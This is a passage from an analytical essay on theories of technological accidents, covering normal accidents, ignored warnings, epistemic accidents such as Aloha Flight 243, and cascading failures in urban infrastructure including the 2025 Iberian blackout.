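The schools do disagree about causes. They make different predictions about whether backups help, whether organisations learn from near misses, and whether training prepares people for surprises. Researchers can study these questions without waiting for a catastrophe. Sagan's evidence is strong on learning, where he found organisations protecting themselves, but weaker on backups, where it has the same bias towards failures as Perrow's examples of harmful safety devices.

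The Berkeley group's cases may also have been less tightly coupled than Perrow's. Perrow already thought that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled, and controllers follow fixed rules that keep planes at least five miles apart, so its good safety record may support his theory. Dulac and colleagues argue more broadly that the Berkeley findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

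Reliability also differs from safety. A system is reliable if it does its job whenever people need it, and safe if it does no serious harm. The two often go together, as when an aircraft's engines keep running. But a sailor who stops flight operations for a false alarm makes the deck safer and the carrier less reliable at launching planes. A chemical plant that keeps running despite every warning may deliver on time for years, even though it is unsafe.

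Nuclear forces had to be reliable, so that the weapons would work whenever a president ordered their use, and safe, so that they would never work otherwise. Borrie cites Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who found that measures to speed up a deliberate launch conflicted with measures to prevent an accidental one. A missile crew that can launch within minutes of a valid order is highly reliable, but it has only minutes to discover that an order is false.

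## Were the hazards unforeseen, or known and ignored?

Perrow and the Berkeley group disagreed about how well an organisation can cope with a failure that nobody predicted. After many disasters, however, investigators find that somebody had predicted the failure. Some writers conclude that most disasters happen because people ignore warnings. Others reply that engineers sometimes rely on reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false, or that a warning stands out from the rest only in hindsight.

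### The incubation period

According to Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), explaining technological disasters was almost entirely a job for engineers until the late 1970s. The British sociologist Barry Turner, whose main work is *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), noticed that the disasters he studied had all followed warnings that people could have acted on, so he called them failures of foresight.

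Turner's incubation period is the time before a disaster when such warnings build up unnoticed or misread. People have settled beliefs about what is dangerous, and they overlook or explain away events that don't fit. Three Mile Island had a period like this. One procedure required the crew to close the second valve behind the relief valve if the drain pipe got hotter than 130°F (54°C). The pipe had been well above that for weeks and nobody had closed the valve, so by the morning of the accident the crew could no longer learn anything from a hot pipe.

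The retrospective *Barry Turner* credits Turner with anticipating ideas that better-known researchers later claimed, including the importance of complexity. But his explanation depends on what people believe, while Perrow's depends on how the equipment is connected. An incubation period can precede a disaster even in a very simple system. Turner also accepted that the warnings may be extremely hard to recognise in practice.

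### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how people can study a warning carefully and still accept the risk. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, and the design did not allow them to be damaged. Yet some boosters had come back from earlier flights with scorched or eroded rings.

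Engineers examined the damage, decided that enough of a safety margin remained, and approved the next flight. When that flight also returned safely, similar damage looked like something they already understood. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as organisations coming to accept a degraded state as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences.

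No one had to act in bad faith for this to happen, because each decision was only slightly different from the one before. This process also explains why the engineers who objected to the cold on the night before the launch had such a difficult case to make. They were asking managers to treat a part as dangerous after everyone had accepted damage to it for years.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

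In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that it was not, and that management failures explain the accident, particularly failures to pass on information. The best evidence for his view comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like Three Mile Island. His crew also cut the injected cooling water too early. But the reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged.

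According to Perrow, an engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated the incident at Davis-Besse, and he and his superiors wanted the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The training department replied that operators already knew not to cut the water, although the crew at Davis-Besse had just done so. The memo then went to the customer service division, which worried that too much water could fill the pressurizer and keep a plant shut for a long time. Months later, an engineer met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about the memo. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off. The engineer didn't know which of the two problems he meant, and didn't follow up.

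An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had worked out much the same sequence on paper. The NRC received his report in November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never told its customers about his concern. Warnings from elsewhere would have had trouble reaching the crew at Three Mile Island anyway. The plant had analysts with no nuclear background do the first screening of these reports, and it held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

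Perrow knew this history but drew a different conclusion. He thought everyone at Babcock & Wilcox had done their job, and that the priority they gave the memo looked wrong only in retrospect. He argued that although each plant is tightly coupled, the organisations around it are loosely coupled, which weakens warnings.

I find Hopkins more convincing. A system accident requires an interaction that people had not anticipated, and engineers had anticipated the one that mattered most. They had not foreseen the closed feedwater valves, but these made little difference to the outcome. Hopkins also thinks Perrow wanted to shift blame away from the operators. As Hopkins says, his own explanation does this equally well, because nobody had sent the crew the memo.

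### Is unforeseeability a misconception?

Kroll and colleagues, who apply the lessons of past disasters to AI, extend this argument to Chernobyl, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger as well as Three Mile Island. They call it a "common misconception" that such disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They say closer examination shows that people knew the hazards well but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. This challenges Perrow less than it seems to, because he also regards Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger as avoidable.

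Their clearest example is Silicon Valley Bank, where staff ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank's risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

They are less consistent about Chernobyl. In one place they blame Soviet haste and officials who played down the hazards, and in another they blame unforeseen interactions between parts that worked as intended. Both can be true, since an organisation in a hurry is less likely to discover interactions, but then the hazard was partly unforeseen.

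Famous disasters are also a biased sample. They attract long inquiries, which turn up old memos warning of the hazard, and no such memo exists for an accident that nobody foresaw.

### Software faults that somebody knew about

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) looks for the origins of military accidents in decisions people made long before the emergency. He argues that contractors often design software with little advice from its future users, who try it only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

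In the last days of the Gulf War in 1991, a Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence system failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The soldiers operating it presumably knew how long it had been running, but not that this was dangerous.

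In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, like an attacking jet. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper. In the mid-1970s, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued fiercely for such an indicator. He was one of the few people on the project who had used similar systems in combat.

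Another explanation for the mistake is closer to Perrow's theory. The system may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US aircraft that was landing. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate report of the US aircraft's descent instead of information about the airliner. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing numbers automatically, and could at least have added an alert.

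Ding concedes more in the case of the Patriots that fired on friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. Tests had already shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar, and nobody had corrected this or included it in the operators' training. But the loss of a US Navy jet had another cause. When several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to discover this in advance.

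Sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain knew about the trouble with its navigation system before the ship collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten of the crew. Operators had regularly disabled the system's touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. When the Navy modernised the system, it had not consulted its own specialists in how people use equipment.

Ding shows that earlier advice from users could have exposed several of these hazards, but not how often such advice prevents accidents. In his only example of success, programmers worked with users to repair the US Air Force's flight-planning software within hours during the 17-day evacuation of Kabul in 2021. A stronger test would compare accident rates over several years for software developed with and without early advice from users.

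### A false belief that passed its tests

The sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents have no history of ignored warnings because the engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. He calls these epistemic accidents. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot section of the cabin's roof and walls tore off. A flight attendant disappeared through the hole, but the pilots landed the plane.

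Boeing's engineers had expected cracks in the aluminium skin to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. If a crack did break through, the metal straps that divided the skin into small panels were meant to turn the tear aside. The skin would then flap open and let the air out without endangering the rest of the plane. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches (about one metre).

The engineers tested these beliefs. They thought a broken engine blade would cause the worst tear, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, to represent twice as many flights as the plane was intended to make, and no major cracks appeared.

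But on the plane that failed, the glue between the sheets of metal had not bonded properly. Salt water seeped in and corroded the sheets, and the corrosion forced them apart and put more stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a whole row of rivet holes. Each was almost impossible to detect. When they suddenly joined, they made a crack too long for the straps to control.

The test fuselage had been new, dry and properly glued. Engineers believed that fatigue depended mainly on how often a cabin was pressurised, so they reproduced the pressurisation and left out age, salt and bad glue. A later test on an old airframe did not reveal the problem either, because its glue was sound and it had not been flying in Hawaii's salt air.

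Repeating these tests would have produced the same reassuring result. To design a better test, engineers would have had to know what else to include. Suppose they had suspected ten conditions, each of which could be present or absent. Testing every combination would have taken 1,024 fuselages (2¹⁰), some of which would have had to age for nearly two decades. Even then, the tests would have covered only those ten conditions. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, says philosophers call this the problem of relevance: engineers testing one theory rely on other theories to decide what a realistic test must contain.

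More testing can still help if somebody doubts the right assumption. In the 1990s a German company altered a soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. Downer reports that the first US safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in living soil, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Scientists have disputed how close the bacterium came to a field trial and how far it might have spread, but the Oregon test showed that it was wrong to assume sterile soil could stand in for living soil.

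Perrow would class the Aloha accident as a component failure, and therefore as avoidable, because a single structure gave way. Downer disagrees, and compares the two kinds of accident as follows:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small failures combine unexpectedly | A reasonable belief is false |
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
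| Same accident again | Unlikely | Likely until engineers find the cause |
| What engineers learn | Little about the parts | Their theory needs correcting |

Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other in 1954, both from metal fatigue that started at the corners of their square windows. Investigators could not work out the cause until after the second crash. By contrast, Downer thinks the exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island might never recur. Davis-Besse is a difficult case for this view, because most of that combination had already occurred there 18 months earlier.

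His reading of Aloha is also disputed. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the failed glue and the fatigue damage. It also criticises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, for not requiring all the joint inspections that Boeing had proposed. The board approved these findings by four votes to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* reports that one passenger noticed a crack while boarding but did not mention it to the crew.

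Downer replies that such investigations conventionally assign blame. The airline said it had followed the regulator's instructions, and it faced few sanctions, if any. He also calls his use of the case "illustrative more than evidential", arguing that if some accidents result from false beliefs, and no test can remove all doubt, epistemic accidents must exist. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are. The two accounts of Aloha also explain different things, since poor inspection explains why a damaged plane was still flying and the false belief about cracks explains why so much of it came off at once.

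### How many warnings came to nothing?

After an accident, people can easily pick out the warning that mattered. In 1981 Perrow wrote that US nuclear plants sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and that the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. In the Three Mile Island control room, one shift supervisor had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit.

Suppose one of those 2,000 reports describes a fault that will cause a serious accident unless somebody acts. A reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of recognising it, but she also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless reports, or about 100 of them. Any report she flags therefore has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being the dangerous one. If she shelves the dangerous report, an investigator will later find that she had a clear warning and may not ask about the harmless reports she also flagged.

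This excuses operators in an emergency more readily than a regulator or a manufacturer, whose engineers have a year to sort through the warnings. It also matters how disruptive a false alarm would be. The engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wanted the company to send its customers a warning, not to have a plant closed, and the company quickly sent one after the accident.

It also matters why a warning was not followed by a disaster. Before Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants without causing one. The valves really had failed, so these were not false alarms. At Davis-Besse, the reactor was running at low power, which gave the crew time to correct their mistake.

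Downer interprets the Challenger disaster differently from Vaughan, arguing that complex machines depart from their predicted performance in countless ways, so engineers could not have known beforehand which departure was dangerous. This may be true of the early damage to the O-rings, but it is less convincing for the final launch, which took place a few degrees above freezing. The presidential commission on the disaster found heat damage to the seals after only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but after every launch in colder weather. In the debate the night before the launch, the engineers had concentrated on flights with damage, which included warm ones, so the link with cold looked weak. Including the flights without damage would have strengthened their warning.

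Criticism made before an accident is the best protection against hindsight bias. Ding cites government auditors of the Aegis system, who finished their interviews four months before the Vincennes fired. They listed many limitations in its testing, including that crews could often guess when and from where a simulated attack would come. But the auditors also reviewed five other weapons systems. To judge how well such criticism predicts disaster, we would need to know what they said about those systems and how each performed.

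### Sorting the cases

Most of these accidents involved several hazards, which fit different meanings of "unforeseeable":

| Meaning | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Nobody could have known | The sudden joining of the cracks on the Aloha plane, probably |
| Knowable, but nobody looked | The false missile tracks of 2003; the Patriot's timing error combined with how long soldiers ran it |
| Known to people without the power to decide | The danger of cutting the water at Three Mile Island; the missing indicator on Aegis; the McCain's touch screen |
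| Known to decision-makers who did not act | Challenger's seals in the cold; Silicon Valley Bank's bonds; the 737 joints that Boeing wanted airlines to inspect |

Some of these placements are debatable. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox had the power to send out the warning, so Three Mile Island would belong in the last row if he understood the warning. The managers who approved Challenger's launch had heard the engineers' objections, but after years of accepting damaged seals they may sincerely have thought the risk was small.

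A hazard's row can also change over time. Downer argues that Fukushima's flood defences reflected the best knowledge of earthquakes when engineers designed the plant, which would put the tsunami in the first row. He concedes that they may no longer have done so by 2011. If so, the tsunami no longer belonged in the first row, because seismologists had learned more while the plant's defences remained inadequate.

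## Do these theories fit the infrastructure of cities?

Most of the accidents described so far happened inside one plant, ship or aircraft. A city's electricity, water, telephone and transport networks usually belong to different organisations, but each depends on the others. An engineer who knows one network thoroughly may not know what will happen to it when another fails.

### How city networks depend on one another

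In 2004 a burst pipe in a Rome telephone exchange disrupted services across the city. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) describe the failure in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*. Water from the pipe, which supplied the exchange's cooling plant, knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Staff then had to shut down the cooling plant for repairs, which made some equipment overheat. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in and baggage services, post offices and banks had delays, and Rome's electricity distributor could no longer monitor or control its network remotely.

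Perrow's theory fits what happened inside the exchange well. Unrelated equipment stood close together, so one leak disabled the power supply and both its backups. The damage outside the building is easier to explain, because the organisations that relied on the exchange lost its services.

In 2001 Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds, and later researchers have kept using their scheme:

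- Physical: one network needs something that another supplies. When much of the north-eastern United States lost electricity in August 2003, water pressure fell because the pumps had no power.
- Cyber: one network needs information that another carries. Rome's electricity distributor lost control of its equipment because of the flooded exchange.
- Geographic: two networks are close enough for one event to damage both. In December 2005 the Buncefield oil depot in England exploded and severely damaged a nearby data centre. According to Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles (2009), in *Infrastructure interdependency analysis*, its servers held patient records for several hospitals.
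- Logical: people's decisions connect the networks. If a railway fails at rush hour, its passengers may drive instead and overload the roads.

The railway example comes from *Reliability and Risk*, where Roe and Schulman stress that networks depend on one another differently during a failure than on a normal day. The road and the railway operate independently until one of them stops. A flooded road affects the electricity supply only when a repair crew must use it to reach a fallen power line. A diagram of the city's normal operation would show neither link, so such links are interactively complex in Perrow's sense.

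The companies involved also have little reason to look for them. Stergiopoulos and colleagues point out that owners usually assess risks within their own organisation, and may not know or care about dangers that begin in another.

### Two networks that collapse together

Physicists have tried to work out how mutual dependence affects networks in general. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks, for example one of power stations and one of computers. Each computer gets its electricity from one power station, and each power station needs one computer to control it. Within each network, links join the stations or computers (the nodes) at random. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to its network's main cluster, the one large group of connected nodes.

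If some power stations fail, their computers fail too, which breaks up the computer network. Computers cut off from the main cluster then stop working and shut down their own power stations. Failures spread back and forth between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail.

Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, and k the average number of links each node has within its own network. A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as p is greater than 1/k. Two networks that depend on each other need:

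p > 2.4554 / k

With four links per node, a single network therefore holds together until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The pair also collapses much more suddenly. Solving the model for four links per node gives these results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
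| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The lone network declines smoothly, while the pair drops from 37 per cent working to nothing when the initial damage rises by two percentage points. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this as the general difference between isolated and interdependent networks. If real cities behaved like this, years of small failures would reveal little about how close a city was to total collapse.

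The model also reverses standard design advice. Hubs, which are nodes with far more links than average, help a single network resist random failures, but they can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links and easily drops out. For a given average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more of these weakly connected nodes.

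But the model leaves out nearly everything people do to protect real networks. In the model, every node depends completely on a single partner and fails as soon as the partner does. Real equipment can keep running for a while after its supply fails. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports that the batteries in 3G mobile phone masts last a few hours, so phones may keep working through a short power cut but not a long one.

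The model also counts a node as working if it has a path to the main cluster. In a real grid, however, when a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines and may overload a distant one. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* compares the simple model with models that represent the physics of the grid. In most of the physics-based models, tighter links between power and communications made the system less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to control the grid during a failure. Engineers should therefore check for the sudden collapse, but it does not follow just because two networks depend on each other.

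### What incident reports show

Researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology studied how often failures spread. They used a database, updated daily, of serious infrastructure failures around the world that were reported in the news. It contained more than 2,375 incidents when Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues published *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (2009), and over 4,500 by their follow-up, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010).

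*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) used such news reports and found that cascades are not rare. But most stopped quickly, and they followed a few paths around energy and telecommunications, usually in one direction. The 2009 study had likewise found hardly any reports of failures spreading because infrastructures depended on each other, the mechanism that drives the collapse in the physicists' model.

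Bloomfield and colleagues received the British part of the data, which covered about six years. They report that 19 of 125 incidents (15 per cent) spread to another infrastructure. They also give a total of 203 British incidents without explaining the difference. With that total, the share would be 9 per cent.

If each link had a 15 per cent chance of passing on a failure, a failure would travel the length of a particular four-link chain about once in 2,000 times (0.15⁴). Real links vary, and a storm can weaken several at once, but the calculation helps to explain why, as Stergiopoulos and colleagues report, failures seldom reach infrastructures four or five steps away. A power cut usually does its damage by disabling many services directly, as the flooded exchange did in Rome.

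Urban cascades are hard to treat as unforeseeable, because it is common knowledge that telephone exchanges need electricity and that banks need telephone exchanges. A bank may not know exactly which exchange it depends on, but it can ask.

Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight. This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. If the danger lies in a rare collapse, a record made up mostly of small cascades provides little evidence about it. The news reports behind the database are also biased in both directions. Failures that inconvenience nobody rarely make the news, so the database may overstate the share of failures that spread. But journalists may also miss the link between two failures and report them as separate events.

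Infrastructure failures do feed back on each other, especially in floods. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, flooding in Hull in 2007 knocked out some of the electricity supply, which stopped pumps and caused more flooding. During Superstorm Sandy in 2012, power cuts in the United States made it harder to pump out floodwater, and fuel shortages then made it harder to restore the power. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020) includes the storm among eight cases in which infrastructures interacted in ways that could not be understood by studying any one of them alone.

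Bloomfield and colleagues note that forecasters had generally predicted the British rainfall of 2007 well, but people had not understood beforehand how the flooded infrastructures depended on one another. At the Ulley Reservoir, people had reported concerns about cracks in the dam, but nobody had reinforced it or prepared for its failure. When the dam seemed likely to collapse, many essential services in the area below had to be switched off as a precaution.

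### The people in the control room

Many cascades may stop early because somebody intervenes. Roe and Schulman studied the electricity, water, telecommunications, shipping and transport networks around San Francisco Bay and the river delta to its east. They argue that such networks keep running mostly because control room operators are skilled at dealing with problems as they arise.

An electricity grid, for example, has generators that differ in age and start-up time, and power lines that tolerate different loads and weather. Roe and Schulman doubt that any one formal model can capture all this variety. Operators learn from experience how their own grid behaves, and can try another generator or route when the planned one fails. If the grid operator knows whom to call at a water company, the company might also agree to delay some pumping while electricity is short, without any change to equipment.

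Such informal cooperation helped keep services running after governments split up many large public utilities. De Bruijne and van Eeten (2007), in *Systems that Should Have Failed*, point out that the technology was becoming more connected as its management became more divided among competing companies. They argue that both Perrow's theory and research on high reliability organisations would predict worse service under these conditions.

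In the two organisations they studied most closely, service stayed about as reliable as before. One was the operator of California's grid, which faced a severe electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001. By their count, reserves fell to 1.5 per cent on 125 days, yet the operator ordered rolling blackouts on only eight days, for a total of 27 hours. Customers went without no more electricity than would supply all the homes in the state for one hour. The other was the Dutch mobile phone company KPN Mobile. Between 1996 and 2001 its number of customers increased sevenfold, while incidents affecting them rose by only 50 per cent.

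De Bruijne and van Eeten found that staff relied less on long-term plans and written procedures, and more on experience, improvisation and informal deals. This supports Perrow's point that operators need freedom when a complex system surprises them. But California's operator worked with companies whose interests conflicted, which suggests that Perrow was too quick to assume that a tightly coupled system needs central command.

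However, both organisations had survived the changes, so the study cannot show how often others failed to. It also found that California's grid was running closer to failure, with more overloaded power lines. Organisations coped partly by gradually redefining what counted as reliable. That may be sensible when conditions change, but it is also how NASA came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle.

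Roe and Schulman cite an engineer's estimate that human and organisational factors cause up to 85 per cent of infrastructure failures. They use it to show why management matters, but it also means that the people who rescue a network can cause it to fail. Their strongest point is that new automation may remove the flexibility operators need, while its designers assume that operators will cope with whatever it cannot handle.

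### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Trains stopped, and hospital staff struggled to keep patients alive. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025), by a man who had worked on disasters in New York for some 25 years, put the number of people affected at more than 50 million. He thought the search for a cause missed the point, and argued that in a tightly coupled and complex system the next catastrophe is triggered rather than caused.

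The course of the collapse fits Perrow's theory well. Official investigations found that the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and that automatic switches disconnected generators to protect them. Some of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Within about half a minute, the peninsula had lost its connection to the French grid and its own supply had failed. Nobody in a control room could have worked out what was happening and stopped it in that time. The switches that protected individual generators also helped to bring down the whole grid, a side effect of the kind Perrow expects from safety devices.

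Investigators had not seen rising voltage cause a blackout in this way in continental Europe before. But grid engineers knew that high voltage makes generators disconnect, and they routinely work to control it. The Spanish government reported in June 2025 that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage on the day of the blackout. The grid operator had scheduled too few suitable power plants, and some of those it scheduled did not do what the rules required.

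The search for causes was worthwhile because it identified specific things people could change. The trigger might have been different on another day, but a grid with more voltage control could have withstood it. People could have discovered the shortage of voltage control beforehand, even though the particular sequence of events was a surprise.

Afterwards, the grid operator blamed the power companies for failing to control the voltage, and they blamed the operator for its planning. Each side could point to a real failing by the other. This comes close to what Beck called organised irresponsibility, although the investigators could say a good deal about who had done what.

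### Stalled taxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams.

Waymo later explained that its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed thousands of dark junctions that day, but sometimes a car sends a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it should go. So many cars sent requests at once during the power cut that some waited a long time for an answer.

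In an invented example, 20 people each answer one request a minute from cars. On a normal day they receive five requests a minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 80 every minute. After ten minutes 800 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 40 minutes. A precaution that is sensible for each car can therefore block the streets when many cars use it at once.

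The remote centre was a shared component, like the exchange in Rome, and the power cut turned it into a common cause of failure. This failure was much easier to foresee than the course of the Iberian blackout. Cities have power cuts, power cuts disable traffic lights, and the company knew what its cars did at a dead light. Someone only had to ask what would happen if hundreds of lights went out together, which a test of one car at one dark junction could not show.

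### A city has no edge

For Perrow, an incident becomes an accident when the damage spreads beyond a single unit. This distinction is easy to apply to a power plant, where a fence marks the edge of the system, but much harder to apply to a city. The flood in Rome disabled the whole exchange, but the exchange was only a unit or subsystem of the telephone network, and perhaps just a part if the system is the city. Whether the flood counts as an accident or an incident therefore depends on how the system is defined.

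Perrow's predictions are about systems, so anyone who calls a city complex and tightly coupled has to decide whether it includes the power station 100 miles away, the fuel supplier abroad and the commuters from the next county. Widening the boundary adds connections, which makes almost any city look more complex. It may also add substitutes and spare supplies, which loosen the coupling.

A city also has nobody in overall charge of its design. Carhart and colleagues call national infrastructure a system-of-systems, meaning that its components are themselves systems, each run by a different organisation for its own purposes. Their clearest example is the disruption of trains at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations in 2019, which happened even though every component behaved as its own rules required. The backup systems did not start because the power supply had not failed badly enough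 to trigger them.

The London case, like the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, is hard to fit into Perrow's definition of a system accident. But Perrow could at least blame the lander's design, because one project was responsible for all of it, whereas the problem in London lay between systems. The designers of the power supply and the designers of the backups may each have met their own specifications, with neither group responsible for comparing the two.

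Carhart and colleagues also observe that one person may expect what surprises another. This problem is worse in a city than in a single plant, because the relevant knowledge is spread across organisations that may compete or have no regular contact. Everyone can fail to foresee an interaction that could have been discovered without new science or new measurements.

### Delays that people get used to

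Perrow wrote about events that take minutes or hours, but some harm in cities builds up over decades without any obvious accident. Ottenburger and Ufer's *Smart cities at risk* warns of congestion in the data networks that increasingly control transport, health care and electricity. As people connect more devices, messages take longer to arrive. Users put up with small delays, especially in entertainment, so they may overlook the problem until it affects something important.

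The reason delays can grow so suddenly is a matter of simple queueing. In a textbook model with one server and random arrivals, the average time a message takes is:

T = s / (1 − u)

Here s is the time needed to process one message when no others are waiting, and u is the fraction of capacity in use. At half capacity a message takes twice as long as it would on an empty network. At 90 per cent it takes ten times as long, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Traffic can therefore grow for years with little trouble before a small further increase slows the network badly.

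Ottenburger and Ufer argue by analogy with German roads, without measuring how close any city is to this point. In the 1960s West Germany had nearly 4.5 million cars and about 2,500 kilometres of motorway. By 2020 Germany had 48.5 million cars and about 13,000 kilometres of motorway. The number of cars per kilometre of motorway had roughly doubled, but the total length of reported traffic jams rose from 33 kilometres in 1963, the year of the first recorded jam, to 850,000 kilometres in 2021.

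Part of this increase must come from better reporting, so it exaggerates how much worse the traffic became. The analogy has other weaknesses. Engineers can often add data capacity far more cheaply than a government can widen a motorway, and a computer that detects congestion can automatically slow its own transmissions in fractions of a second, while drivers have no equivalent that works as fast. Engineers began to use such automatic controls widely after parts of the internet repeatedly became so congested in 1986 that hardly any data got through.

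Ottenburger and Ufer reply that data networks have finite physical capacity but lack some of the limits on road traffic, such as driving licences and vehicle inspections. They accept that data congestion is not yet a systemic risk, one that threatens the whole system a city relies on. Their argument is a reason to measure delays in critical services now, but it cannot show that a crisis is coming.

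If they are right, the cause would be many devices that each work as intended and add a little traffic, rather than a design flaw or a combination of faults. Beck's account of harm as a by-product of normal industry fits this better than Perrow's theory. Barry Turner's incubation period also fits, except that people notice these warning signs every day and have learned to see them as a nuisance.

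### Which streets lose service?

Beck's theory applies less to the ordinary failures of a city than to climate change or nuclear accidents. A burst pipe in a telephone exchange has a known location, a repair bill and an owner. People can prevent many such failures by inspecting and replacing old equipment, which depends more on funding than on a new theory of modernity.

His theory also does not show who will lose service. During California's rolling blackouts, utilities cut power in some places to keep the rest of the grid working. If a city protects the circuits that serve its hospitals, homes on those circuits keep their power too, while people a few streets away may lose theirs repeatedly. If the pumps in a tall building stop, the top floors lose water before the ground floor. Neither difference necessarily follows wealth, although a rich household can more easily buy a generator or move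 into a hotel.

Data networks raise the same question. Ottenburger and Ufer note that engineers can protect critical services by sending their messages first, but low-priority users then wait longer. This choice is closer to Beck's later work, in which he asked who has the power to shift hazards onto others. Answering that for a particular city requires examining its circuit maps and its rules for cutting off supply.

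### From cities to global networks

In 2015, the sociologist Miguel Centeno and his colleagues extended Perrow's mechanism from single plants to the whole world. They argued that trade, finance, food supply and other global networks have become so interdependent that a local failure can spread and threaten the entire system. Companies have also saved money by keeping smaller stocks and relying on fewer suppliers, which removes slack that might contain a disturbance.

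The argument explains why a company can suffer when a distant supplier it has never heard of fails. But global networks have even less of a boundary than cities, so it is even harder to decide what counts as the system. After the year 2000, Perrow himself had come to doubt that separate systems were so tightly coupled. A wider network can also help a city recover. If one region's harvest fails, traders can buy grain from another.

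Perrow's idea of coupling suggests that these networks should behave differently. A shipment of grain takes weeks to cross an ocean, which gives buyers time to find another supplier or use up their stocks. A bank payment or share sale can take less than a second, and other firms may react before anyone has checked whether it was a mistake. His theory should therefore fit financial networks better than food supply, though both are global.

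## What happened when trading algorithms interacted?

Sociologists first studied at length how automated agents affect one another in financial markets. Over the past few decades, computer programs have replaced the traders who shouted orders across trading floors. A trading algorithm decides what to buy or sell and sends the order without human approval, and the fastest can respond to a market change within millionths of a second.

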